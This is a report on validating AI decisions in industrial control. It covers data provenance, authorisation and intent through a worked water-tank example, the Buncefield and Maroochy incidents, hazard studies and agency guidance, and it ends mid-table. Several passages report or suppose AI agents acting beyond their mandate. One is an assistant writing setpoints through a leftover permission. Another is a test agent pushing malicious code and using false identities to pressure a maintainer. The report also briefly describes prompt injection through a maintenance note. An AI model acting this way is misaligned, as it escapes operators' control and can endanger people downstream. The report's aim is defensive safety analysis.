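# Validating where AI decisions in industrial control systems come from and who authorised them

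## How AI enters industrial control, and what has to be checked

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks, the breakers of a power grid or the distillation columns of a chemical plant. Fixed programs and human operators have long given most of the commands, but companies now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to recommend settings, adjust a process while it runs and draft the programs that control computers execute. An operator, engineer or auditor who has to answer for one of these decisions needs to find out what data, model and software produced it (provenance), who authorised the AI system to make it (authority), and whether it fits what the plant is meant to do (intent).

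In an invented example, a water tank holds 1,000 m³ and is 70% full. Consumers draw 100 m³ an hour and the inlet pipe normally supplies the same amount, so the level stays constant.

### From the sensor to the business office

A flow meter on the inlet pipe measures the incoming water and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps and motors. The PLC compares each reading with its setpoint, the target value for the flow, here 100 m³/h. If the meter reads 96, the PLC opens the inlet valve a little. It repeats this cycle for as long as the plant runs. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this circuit of sensor, controller and actuator in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) as a control loop, with cycle times from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can be nested. A slower outer loop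 might track the tank's level and send a new flow setpoint to the faster inner loop whenever the level strays from its target. An AI system that changes setpoints replaces the outer loop, while the PLC continues to move the valve.

The reading also goes up to a screen in the control room, the human-machine interface, which shows the operator the flow, level and valve position and accepts new setpoints. A supervisory system runs behind the screen. Utilities with equipment spread over a region, such as water and pipeline companies, use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), while a refinery or chemical works on a single site generally has a distributed control system (DCS). A database called the historian logs the readings for use by maintenance planners and business systems.

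Commands come down by the same path. A control action is a command that changes a physical process or a device that controls it. Entering a new setpoint and loading a new program into the PLC are control actions, but reading the level is not.

Engineers usually describe this stack with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels 0 to 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, lists typical uses of AI for each level.

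| Purdue level | What sits there | At the example tank | Typical AI, after CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Flow meter, level sensor, inlet valve | Readings that train predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Local supervision: SCADA, DCS, operator screens | The control-room screen | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
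| 3 | Site-wide supervision, historians | The log of levels and flows | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Planning and billing | Language models and AI agents for workflows, analysis of plant data |

Predictive models learn from past data to estimate a number or sort a case into a category, and they are found mostly at levels 0 to 3. Large language models (LLMs), which generate text in reply to a prompt, belong at levels 4 and 5 in this scheme, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Developers usually build some randomness into an LLM, so the same question can produce different answers, which makes a decision harder to reproduce later. AI agents are programs that use such models to decide and act on their own. The scheme describes typical practice in late 2025, but at least one vendor now sells a control-room assistant that uses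 language models at level 2.

### Why the safety system stands apart

The tank also has a separate level sensor, with its own logic and shut-off valve, that closes the inlet when the level reaches 95%. This trip is a small safety instrumented system, which uses separate sensors, logic and actuators to bring a process to a safe state when it passes a limit.

Safety systems are kept separate so that one fault cannot disable both the control and the protection. If the PLC and the trip shared one level sensor, and that sensor froze at 70%, the tank could overfill without the trip acting. Engineers historically kept safety systems physically and logically apart from the rest of the control system, with no network connection between them. NIST notes that some modern designs exchange data with the ordinary controls. One vendor may also supply both in a single device, though the safety part must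 still meet IEC 61511, the international standard for such systems. At a plant with an integrated design, somebody therefore has to verify that no path leads from the AI system to the safety logic, whereas the wiring of a stand-alone safety system largely rules out such a path.

A trip also does not cover every hazard. Suppose the company that runs the tank lets an AI optimiser set the inflow anywhere between 50 and 150 m³/h. At 150 m³/h, the tank gains 50 m³ an hour and fills the 250 m³ between the 70% and 95% levels in five hours. The trip then closes the inlet. At 50 m³/h, the tank loses 50 m³ an hour and runs dry in 14 hours. The trip does not prevent this because it guards only against overfilling.

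### Four roles for AI, and how much of each is real

AI can advise an operator, change setpoints, write or alter control logic (the program inside the PLC), or respond to faults and attacks. The AI's role probably matters more to an auditor than the type of model, because it largely determines how many people can check the model's output before it affects the physical process.

Some of the best-documented uses of AI in industrial control are advisory. Evonik Oxeno, a German chemicals business, runs models at its Marl and Antwerp sites that recommend operating conditions within seconds, according to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, from November 2026. These grey-box models combine AI with descriptions of the thermodynamics and reaction rates of the process, and draw on more than a million simulations that Evonik computed beforehand. Operators review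 the recommendations before they adjust anything. Evonik's own researchers associate one such dashboard with a 6% average fall in daily steam use. The company is also developing an automatic transfer of results to the control system. The system would then change setpoints instead of only giving advice, possibly without any change to the model.

Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant brings language models into the control room. Chevron and TotalEnergies tried it in live operation before its commercial launch, and Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* reports that its warnings come 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm. Waterworks have comparable tools. WaterWorld's *Usalco launches digital solutions division to expand AI-driven water treatment optimization* describes Usalco's Virtual Jar, which lets operators model a chemical dose before they change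 the real one.

Fewer systems act on a running process without an operator entering the command. The clearest case is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where Yokogawa (2025), the control-system supplier, reported in October that several AI agents directly control the removal of acid gas. The agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions bring the best result. Yokogawa trained them in a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability, and connected them through its existing control system to use the plant's safety functions. Their control grew in three phases. The early results, including a 10 to 15% cut in steam and in amine (the solvent that absorbs the gas), are Yokogawa's own figures, published before the detailed evaluation was complete.

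There may be more such sites. In Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), Robert M. Lee, the security company's chief executive, mentions "some early deployments" of decision-making agents in battery, solar and wind farms and in mining. He names none of them, and Dragos sells monitoring for these environments, so his account is better evidence that industry is moving towards such agents than of how many sites use them.

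The main evidence of AI entering control logic is the Eigen Engineering Agent from Siemens (2026), on sale since April 2026. It writes PLC code, configures devices and revises its work until it meets preset benchmarks. In June Siemens (2026) added a function that generates a whole control project from a plain-language description of a machine. The company reported more than 100 firms in 19 countries as pilot customers in April and gave the same figures for users in June, so growth is hard to judge. A tool of this kind runs on an engineer's computer, and its physical effect can come much later. A valve might move next year because of a line the agent wrote, in a plant where no AI is running. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026), two practitioners at the engineering firm ACS, treat rewriting a live plant's logic with no human involved as a longer-term prospect.

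The use of AI to respond to faults is still mostly at the research stage. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) covers faults that fall outside a plant's programmed responses. Operators today must work out how to handle these faults themselves, using alarms, procedures and diagrams. In the tutorial, an LLM proposes recovery steps, and a separate validator uses symbolic rules or simulation to check every proposal before it reaches the equipment.

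*OperAItor* (2026) provides a simulated acetone plant for testing such designs, with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions. When no agent intervenes, 18 of its fault scenarios stop the plant, costing $399,000 at the benchmark's assumed prices. The framework compares five validation setups: none, a second LLM as judge, a simulation of the plant, and fixed rules with or without a projection of the consequences.

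Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise said on 21 October 2026 that they would develop agents to recommend or initiate corrective action, with control-system monitoring and cybersecurity among the first uses. The existing system, at the paper producer CMPC Chile, monitors the health of the controls, according to Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents*.

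Other products announced in 2026 had also not yet been proven in a plant. Automation World's *Emerson Expands Ovation AI Portfolio with New Intelligent Agents* reports that Emerson introduced five monitoring and advisory agents for power and water plants in July, with launch planned for the autumn. Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune* describes RLCore's new layer for water plants, which keeps learning while it adjusts them. Continual learning would complicate an audit, because the version of the model that made a decision may no longer exist when auditors examine that decision.

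Krans and Idzikowski judge that most industrial deployments of agents are in the earliest phase, where the agent monitors, flags anomalies and leaves the decision to a person. TechTarget's *Industrial AI agents are not autonomous equipment* likewise finds that agents coordinate work more than they control machines, and that their use in production is limited. This is compatible with Lee's report that a few early adopters are further ahead. But Krans and Idzikowski add that engineers and operators are trying out AI tools on their own, often without clear rules from their organisations. Public lists of deployments therefore probably miss some of the real use, and nobody has settled who may do what in those cases.

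### Provenance, authority and intent

Provenance, authority and intent can each fail independently of the other two. Provenance is the traceable history of a decision: its input data, model, software, instructions and configuration. Authority is the right to issue a given control action on a given asset, and it has to come from someone entitled to grant it. Intent is what the designers and owners specified the process and the AI function to do, and within what limits.

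Suppose the level sensor that feeds the tank's optimiser is stuck at 50% while the tank is actually 70% full. The optimiser is meant to refill a half-empty tank and has permission to set an inflow of up to 150 m³/h, so it sets 150. The decision is authorised and fits the optimiser's purpose, but the reading behind it is wrong. Because the reading never rises, the optimiser never reduces the inflow, and after five hours only the independent trip prevents an overflow. A log that accurately stored the 50% reading would not by itself expose the fault, so anyone tracing the decision also has to check whether the sensor reading was correct.

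Researchers at the Swedish institute RISE saw much the same thing in a simulated timber kiln, according to etn.se's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent detected the faulty sensor"). The agents could diagnose faults and request actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor gradually drifted, none of the AI models in the trial identified the error, and the simulated timber was damaged without an alarm. The limits on the agents' actions did not protect against a false reading.

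Now suppose every reading at the tank is accurate. The operators want the level at 80% before a maintenance job, and a control-room assistant correctly calculates that an inflow of 120 m³/h for five hours will add the missing 100 m³. The company installed the assistant to give advice, but a leftover network permission lets it write the setpoint itself, and it does so without authorisation from anyone entitled to give it. The tank reaches the level the operators wanted, so they have no reason to investigate, even though the assistant could use the same permission to send a wrong command just as easily.

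A command can fail to carry out what people intended even when the data is sound and the permission is valid. Suppose a tank exists to keep consumers supplied, but the developers of its optimiser have instructed it only to minimise the cost of pumping. Electricity is expensive all day, so the optimiser sets the inflow to 50 m³/h, the bottom of its permitted range, and leaves it there. The tank is empty after 14 hours, although an auditor could trace the command to accurate readings, a known version of the model and a proper authorisation.

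## Why a wrong command in a plant differs from a data breach

A data breach exposes information to people who have no right to see it. Security staff usually respond by locking the accounts involved, working out which records leaked and telling the people affected. A wrong command in a plant can do damage without exposing any information. Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* describes a hypothetical attack on a water utility, in which a hijacked engineering workstation changes a controller setting while the operators' display still shows a normal process. The utility's customer files stay intact, but the tap water may not be safe. Restoring files from a backup would not show whether the utility could trust its controllers or displays.

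### How much time the tank allows

At the example tank, the optimiser now sends an inflow command of 300 m³/h, twice the permitted maximum, and nothing between it and the PLC blocks the command. All figures for the tank remain illustrative. Consumers still draw 100 m³/h, so the tank gains 200 m³ an hour. It needs another 250 m³ to reach the 95% trip level, which takes 75 minutes. If the trip fails, the tank takes in a further 50 m³ and overflows 90 minutes after the command.

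The same command leaves less time when the tank is fuller or when consumers draw less.

| Inflow command (illustrative) | Level at the start | Consumers draw | Time to the trip level | Time to overflow if the trip fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m³/h | 70% | 100 m³/h | 5 hours | 6 hours |
| 300 m³/h | 70% | 100 m³/h | 75 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 300 m³/h | 70% | 40 m³/h (night) | 58 minutes | 69 minutes |
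| 300 m³/h | 85% | 100 m³/h | 30 minutes | 45 minutes |

Within that time somebody has to notice the rising level, conclude that the command is wrong and correct the inflow. An engineer who spends the first hour finding out which version of the model sent the command has 15 minutes left before the trip level. The operators therefore have to make the process safe before they find out why it went wrong, where the command came from and who authorised it.

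Cancelling the command also does not remove the water. After an hour the tank holds 200 m³ too much, and even with the inlet fully closed, consumers need two hours to draw that off. That delay is only a nuisance, but nobody can reverse a burst pipe or a chemical overdose that people have already drunk. Data breaches can be irreversible too, since a company cannot recall a leaked medical record. But once thieves have copied a database, another hour of investigation usually adds little to the loss, whereas at the tank it adds another 200 m³.

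Breach investigations also have much longer deadlines. European data-protection law generally requires a company to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of a breach. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists far longer delays from 2026, all in incidents that AI agents caused. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies. The author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, chose these cases to support an argument, and the delays measure different things, so they are weak evidence about the average breach.

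Industrial companies may be no faster. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in the trade magazine POWER that operators of critical infrastructure take months to discover and recover from cyber incidents. He gives no data, and his company sells security services to these operators. If he is roughly right, a plant cannot rely on its ordinary security investigation to catch a wrong command in time.

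### The tank at Buncefield

A real tank overflowed in much this way on 11 December 2005 at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London. Britain's safety and environment regulators reconstructed the night in *Buncefield: Why did it happen?* (2011). Shortly after 3 a.m., the level gauge on a petrol tank stuck while a pipeline kept filling the tank, so the control-room display showed a constant level. The gauge's alarms relied on the same reading, so none sounded.

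The tank also had an independent high-level switch that should have stopped the flow. It did not work because the installers had not fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the working position. They had not understood what the padlock was for. Petrol began to spill from the roof at about 5:37 and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at 6:01. The explosion injured 43 people, and the depot burned for days.

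AI played no part in the Buncefield accident, but the accident is relevant because an AI optimiser reading that gauge would have received the same false reading as the operators, and because the independent protection failed on the same night as the gauge. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, so the fault was familiar. The last time it stuck, the tank overflowed about two and a half hours later, and the explosion followed 24 minutes after that. The 90 minutes assumed for the example tank is therefore not extreme.

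### When switching off is the dangerous choice

Security staff in an office can often disconnect a suspicious machine and lose only a few hours of work, but disconnecting a machine in a plant can cause the harm they are trying to prevent. Hardly anyone suffers if an outsider learns that the tank is 70% full, but if somebody closes the inlet and leaves it closed, consumers run out of water after seven hours. Plant operators therefore usually put safety first, then availability, then confidentiality. NIST released a new draft of its OT security guide on 21 September 2026. According to Eurasia Review, the draft treats safety, reliability and performance as requirements that security measures must not sacrifice.

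Recent attacks show what a loss of availability can cause. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that over six months attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding. They also disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Low water pressure can allow contaminated groundwater to enter the mains through leaks.

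Stopping the AI system does not stop the process. If the operators switch off the optimiser ten minutes after its command, the PLC still holds 300 m³/h as its setpoint and goes on filling the tank. The operators also have to enter a safe value, here 100 m³/h, and somebody has to take over the optimiser's adjustments. A waterworks can run on a fixed inflow for a while. A chemical reactor may be riskier, because some reactions go on producing heat after the feed has stopped, and a shutdown that also cuts power to the cooling pumps can make the reactor overheat. Engineers have to work out in advance, for each process, what the plant should do when the AI system is switched off and how to shut the process down safely.

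Researchers are now considering whether to give this decision to AI as well. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent for responding to intrusions in OT. The agent trained on 14 days of network traffic and uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. Packet counts can reveal unusual traffic, but on their own they would not show whether the tank was at 70% or 94%, and a reboot could be harmless at one level and dangerous at the other.

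In May, CISA (2026), the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published advice on AI agents. Its central recommendation, as quoted by the software company TinyFish, is to plan deployments by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". In a plant, reversibility has to apply to the physical state as well as to the software. An operator can restore a tank's old setpoint in a second, but the tank can take hours to return to its old level.

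### Harm without an intruder

Investigators of a data breach often begin by looking for an intruder, but a wrong command in a plant may not involve one. An operator who means to enter 100 m³/h and types 300 uses a valid account, a permitted screen and the normal network path, so neither a password check nor a firewall would detect the mistake.

The best-known case of unauthorised commands at a waterworks involved an outsider with inside knowledge. Vitek Boden had worked for the contractor that installed radio-controlled equipment at the sewage pumping stations of Maroochy Shire in Queensland, Australia. Marshall Abrams and Joe Weiss describe in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008) how he sent commands to the stations on 46 occasions between February and April 2000, after the council refused him a job. Pumps failed to run when they should have, and alarms did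 not reach the central computer. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage ran into parks, rivers and a hotel's grounds.

No AI was involved at Maroochy Shire either. The failure was that the equipment accepted correctly formatted messages from someone who no longer had the authority to send them. Staff took time to establish that someone was sending the messages because they first looked for faults in the newly installed system, and the spills continued while they investigated.

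Tighter network access would have made Boden's attack harder, but it does not stop harmful commands from legitimate sources. Eurasia Review points out that an engineering workstation sometimes has to program a controller, so the plant must leave a path open for it. If an attacker takes over the workstation, the firewall lets the harmful program through because it comes from an approved machine.

An AI agent can misuse such a path without any attacker. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* distinguishes between an account's permission to use a tool and the uses that a particular task allows. The advisory assistant at the tank used its leftover network permission in a way that its task did not allow.

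There is some experimental evidence that agents overstep in this way. The same article reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm. It had allowed internet access and disabled some safeguards to find out what the models could do, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for commercial products, let alone for agents in a plant. The test does show that an agent can pursue an approved goal by unapproved means.

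### What the October 2026 practices cover

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA have now given this kind of event its own category. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published on 16 October, sets out ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. An executive order told federal agencies to use the new term in place of the old one, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov.

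The agencies define a control incident as an AI agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set on its task, or the measures that ensure human oversight. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, for example when an agent breaks into another company's network on its own initiative. But a control incident can also happen entirely outside computer networks, and the agencies' first example is an agent that moves physical actuators in unauthorised ways.

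The word "uninstructed" in NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a control incident excludes actions directed by an adversary. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a maintenance note that leads the control-room assistant to set the inflow to 300 m³/h, which security researchers call prompt injection. The agencies count the resulting action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. If the optimiser exceeds its limit of 150 m³/h without anyone having told it to, the event fits their definition.

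In the National Law Review, lawyers summarising the practices write that the question is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. A developer needs to distinguish that from an attack in order to correct the model's behaviour. TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot, and for a plant the criticism seems fair. The tank fills at 200 m³ an hour whether the agent departed from its mandate or was attacked, and the operators cannot wait to find out which. The distinction helps the investigation afterwards, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to start the emergency response.

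The stuck sensor from the first tank example fits neither category, because the optimiser stayed within its limits and nobody attacked it. NIST appears to be aware of this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the institute plans to revise its general guide to incident response and is considering two parts, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. A wrong command based on a faulty reading seems to belong in the second. The plans follow a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that agents may fail faster than people can respond.

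The October practices are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they "may also apply" to companies that deploy such agents. The definition of an agent describes systems that typically contain a generative model, so it is unclear whether a reinforcement-learning controller such as Yokogawa's at the Fadhili gas plant would count.

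A plant could still adopt many of the measures. At a waterworks, it makes sense to limit an agent's access to what its task requires and to keep its logs where the agent cannot alter them. The National Law Review summary recommends replaying an incident to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught it. An operator could do that with a simulation of the tank.

Other measures need adapting. The practices call for monitoring the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network, but not the physical process. The tank's level and inflow would be the most direct signs of a problem. The practices also recommend shutting down an affected agent automatically and pausing similar ones. In a training laboratory, the main loss is computing time. A company that ran the same optimiser at 20 tanks would need 20 safe setpoints and enough staff to watch the levels before it could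 safely shut down or pause the agents.

### No confirmed case so far

No public source appears to confirm that an AI system's decision has caused physical harm through the controls of a plant, grid or waterworks. According to Help Net Security, nobody has publicly attributed the recent attacks on water utilities or the British power plant to AI. The timber damage in the Swedish kiln trial was simulated.

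AI agents have caused incidents outside industrial plants. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026, and its author estimates that the true number is above 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party. The named victims include the AI platform Hugging Face, an Australian government health portal and US State Department web forms. None is an industrial plant, but some of the affected companies remain anonymous. Writing in POWER, Simonovich urges infrastructure operators to treat these events as near misses.

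The absence of a confirmed case is weak evidence that the risk is low. Few plants let AI act without an operator, so there has been little opportunity for such harm. Companies also tend to keep accidents private when they don't have to report them, and investigators may not recognise AI's role. For example, if a valve fails because of control logic that an AI agent wrote, the accident report may record only a programming error.

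### Where the contrast is weaker

Many wrong commands do no harm. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that a value that a controller accepts may be irrelevant to the process, control logic may overwrite it, or its effect may be too weak to last. At the tank, the valve might be too small to pass 300 m³/h, or a slower control loop might reset the inflow a minute later. Even if the command takes full effect, a working trip prevents a flood by closing the inlet after 75 minutes, and the 950 m³ in the tank then supplies consumers for nine and a half hours. The operators would still have an incident to investigate.

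A log entry showing that the PLC accepted a command does not prove physical harm. An auditor also needs the valve position, the measured flow and the later tank levels. Records can also fail to show a real hazard. At Buncefield, the recorded level looked normal when the petrol tank was about to overflow.

Some data breaches also put lives at risk. In February 2022, a British defence official mistakenly sent a spreadsheet outside the government. It contained the details of almost 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to the UK, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. The government discovered the leak only in August 2023 and secretly arranged to bring thousands of people to Britain. A later official review judged that appearing in the spreadsheet was unlikely by itself to make someone a target, but ministers had to act before they knew that. The leak involved no intruder and nobody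 could reverse it, so neither feature is unique to industrial control.

A breach can also lead to a wrong command. Stolen network drawings show an attacker which controller fills the tank, and a stolen password may let the attacker change its setpoint. The theft might go unnoticed for months and have no effect on the water. Once somebody uses the password to set the inflow to 300 m³/h, the operators have 75 minutes before the water reaches the trip level.

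## Deciding which actions AI may take

Once a wrong command has reached the PLC, the operators of the example tank may have little more than an hour to correct it. The company therefore has to decide beforehand which commands an AI system may send. Engineers can work this out in five steps: list the AI components and everything that depends on them, list the control actions each component can cause, find the worst credible consequence of each action, assign a risk class, and name the person responsible for the decision. All figures for the tank are illustrative.

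### Listing the AI and what depends on it

In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies advise plant operators to inventory their AI components and any components that rely on them. Companies can easily miss the indirect connections. Suppose the waterworks has an optimiser that sets the inflow, a control-room assistant that gives advice, and an engineering agent that writes PLC code. A fourth model, in the business office, forecasts the next day's water demand. Nobody in the office thinks of it as part of the control system, but the optimiser reads the forecast and fills the tank before a predicted peak, so a bad forecast changes the inflow.

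Vendors also build AI into ordinary devices, sometimes with an internet connection. The agencies advise buyers to demand explicit details in the contract, including the product's software components and where the model runs, as well as a way to turn the AI features off. Purchase records won't include tools that engineers and operators try out on their own, so whoever compiles the inventory also has to ask staff and check network traffic.

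For each component, the inventory should give the version, the data it reads, the equipment it can write to and the person who can switch it off. Engineers should test the write access instead of copying it from the design documents, which would list the assistant with the leftover network permission as read-only.

The next list contains the control actions that each component can cause, directly or through an operator who follows its advice. The assistant can change the inflow without accessing the PLC if operators enter whatever it recommends. Sinclair Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, makes this point in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) and notes that advice can also change how operators interpret alarms and which repairs they do first.

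### Finding the worst credible consequence

Process engineers already use the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to find out what a wrong command could do. A team of operators, process engineers and control engineers divides the plant into sections and combines a property such as flow with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no". For each resulting deviation, such as "no flow", the team asks what could cause it, what would follow and what would stop it.

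At the tank's inlet, "more flow" covers the optimiser's command of 300 m³/h, which causes an overflow after 90 minutes if the trip fails. "Less flow" covers a setpoint of 50 m³/h, which empties the tank in 14 hours. "No flow" covers a closed inlet, which empties it in seven hours. When the control system includes AI, the team should also ask about timing and data, such as what happens if the model uses yesterday's readings.

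The team should treat any command that the connection lets through as credible, whatever the model has done so far. If nothing blocks 300 m³/h, the study has to include it, even if the optimiser never commanded more than 130 m³/h in a year of operation. A fixed limit outside the AI system would remove that case, but an instruction in the model's prompt would not, because the model might fail to follow it.

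A HAZOP usually does not establish how often an accident would happen, so engineers add a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) for the serious cases. They multiply the estimated frequency of the initial error by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Suppose the optimiser sends a harmfully high command once a year and the trip fails one time in 100 when needed. The tank then overflows about once in 100 years. If the company accepts only one overflow in 1,000 years, it needs another safeguard that works at least nine times in ten. An alarm at 85% might be enough, since the operators would have 45 minutes before an overflow at 300 m³/h.

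This multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. An alarm that relies on the optimiser's level sensor would stay silent if that sensor stuck, as the gauge's alarms did at Buncefield. The operators' response also isn't independent if they ask the AI assistant whether the alarm is real.

The estimate of one harmful command a year is the weakest part of the calculation. Engineers have decades of failure records for pumps and valves, but none for a newly installed model. Under IEC 61511, analysts may not assume that an ordinary control system has a dangerous failure less often than about once in 11 years, unless its builders met the standard's requirements. A lower failure rate for an AI optimiser would be hard to justify.

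The trip protects only against overfilling. If the only safeguard against emptying the tank is a low-level alarm that operators miss one time in ten, one harmfully low command a year will empty it about once a decade.

### Three risk classes

A plant can sort the resulting list into three classes. In the "observe" class, an AI system reads data, calculates and reports, but causes no control action. In the "adjust" class, it moves a setpoint within a range the owner has authorised in advance. The "change state" class covers starting, stopping, opening, closing, restarting or reprogramming equipment, and any setpoint outside the authorised range. Commands in a higher class must carry stronger evidence of authority.

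| Action at the tank (illustrative) | Worst credible consequence | Risk class |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast tomorrow's level for a report that no other system reads | A wrong number in the report | Observe |
| Set the inflow between 50 and 150 m³/h while the level is between 40% and 85% | The level reaches a limit within hours and the conventional controls take over | Adjust |
| Recommend an inflow in the same range to an operator | The same wrong setpoint, if the operator accepts it unchecked | Adjust |
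| Close the inlet valve | Consumers run out of water after seven hours | Change state |
| Load new logic into the PLC | The PLC ignores the inflow limit, possibly months later | Change state |

The level needs limits because a range of setpoints is not safe by itself. An inflow of 50 m³/h is harmless for an hour, but a night shift that looks after many sites might not notice it for 14 hours. With the limit at 40%, the optimiser loses control after six hours, when the tank still holds 400 m³, or four hours' supply. The company should check that limit with a sensor the optimiser does not use. Establishing the full safe operating envelope is a separate task, but every value in an "adjust" range has to be tolerable for as long as a mistake could go unnoticed.

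The table omits changes to the trip level because the company should not authorise an AI system to make them at all. Koelemij would bar AI from altering shutdown logic or trip settings and from suppressing or bypassing safety functions. He argues that process safety starts from the assumption that every operator, controller and sensor will eventually be wrong, so the system that optimises the process must not also protect it.

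One named person has to be responsible for each decision. At the tank this would probably be the operations manager, who answers for the water supply and can withdraw the permission. The optimiser's supplier knows the model better but does not bear the consequences of an empty tank. The responsible person should repeat the classification when the model, its data, the equipment or the staffing changes. A range that was safe with an operator on site all night may not be safe after the company moves the night shift to a remote control room.

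### How a sound classification goes wrong

A series of permitted changes can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the company lets the optimiser raise the inflow by no more than 10 m³/h each hour, up to 150 m³/h, but sets no limits on the tank level. After five increases the tank is 85% full, and two hours later the trip closes the inlet, although no single change looked unusual. Koelemij warns that an attacker could use such small, plausible changes to gradually reduce a plant's safety margin without setting off an alarm.

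The moves can also add up across equipment. If one optimiser runs 20 such tanks and raises every inflow from 100 to 150 m³/h at the same time, the pumping station that feeds them has to supply another 1,000 m³/h. The hazard study of a single tank would not reveal this. The owner therefore has to limit both the size of each move and the combined effect of moves over time and across the tanks.

In Smart Industry's *Where AI belongs in OT and why secure integration matters* (2026), the security consultant Denrich Sananda warns that operators who receive too many alerts may begin to approve them automatically. The company might have put the assistant in the "observe" class because a person always made the decision. But if operators accept all 200 of its recommendations in a month unchanged, the assistant is in practice setting the inflow. This doesn't prove carelessness, because the recommendations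 may all have been good, but it is a reason to test whether the operators would catch a bad one. The table therefore classifies the recommended action and treats human approval as a safeguard that can fail.

People may also put an action in a lower class to avoid a check. For example, a project team that wants its optimiser to shut off the inflow without asking anyone could request a range of 0 to 150 m³/h and describe the shutdown as an adjustment to 0, which makes it look like a small change of setpoint. Someone outside the project should compare each action's class with the consequence recorded in the hazard study, and the team should not be able to change the class by renaming the action.

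### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

The nine agencies published their guidance on 3 December 2025 and organised it around four principles.

Their first principle is to understand AI. Plant staff should know how a model can fail, including by becoming less accurate as conditions move away from its training data. They should be able to check its output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. They also need to keep the skills to run the plant by hand.

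The second principle is to consider whether AI suits the task, and whether an established technology would do it just as well. The agencies give the example of a hypothetical generator maintenance system that should warn of failures 30 days ahead and cut downtime by 25%, with few false alarms. The principle also covers protecting plant data, setting requirements for vendors and connecting AI to existing equipment. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it permanent inbound access.

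Under the third principle, establishing governance and assurance, companies assign responsibilities, test the AI away from live equipment first, and set thresholds at which the plant reverts to non-AI controls. The fourth principle, embedding oversight and failsafe practices, includes the inventory, logs of inputs and outputs, and plans for bypassing or replacing an AI system that fails.

The agencies' firmest statement is that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because AI may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. They are less strict about ordinary control. They advise plants to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process, and to be cautious because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI rewrites control logic, they suggest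 using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors as points at which a person can step in.

The agencies state that following the document is voluntary. They also don't rank control actions by their consequences, so a company that follows all four principles still has to decide for itself whether its optimiser may close a valve.

### Distance from the safety system

The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies AI differently, by how close it is to a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report unchanged. The report defines six usage levels, and the table adds invented examples from the tank.

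| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the tank (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | A model decides when the trip closes the inlet |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automatic decisions | A model diagnoses faults in the trip's sensor |
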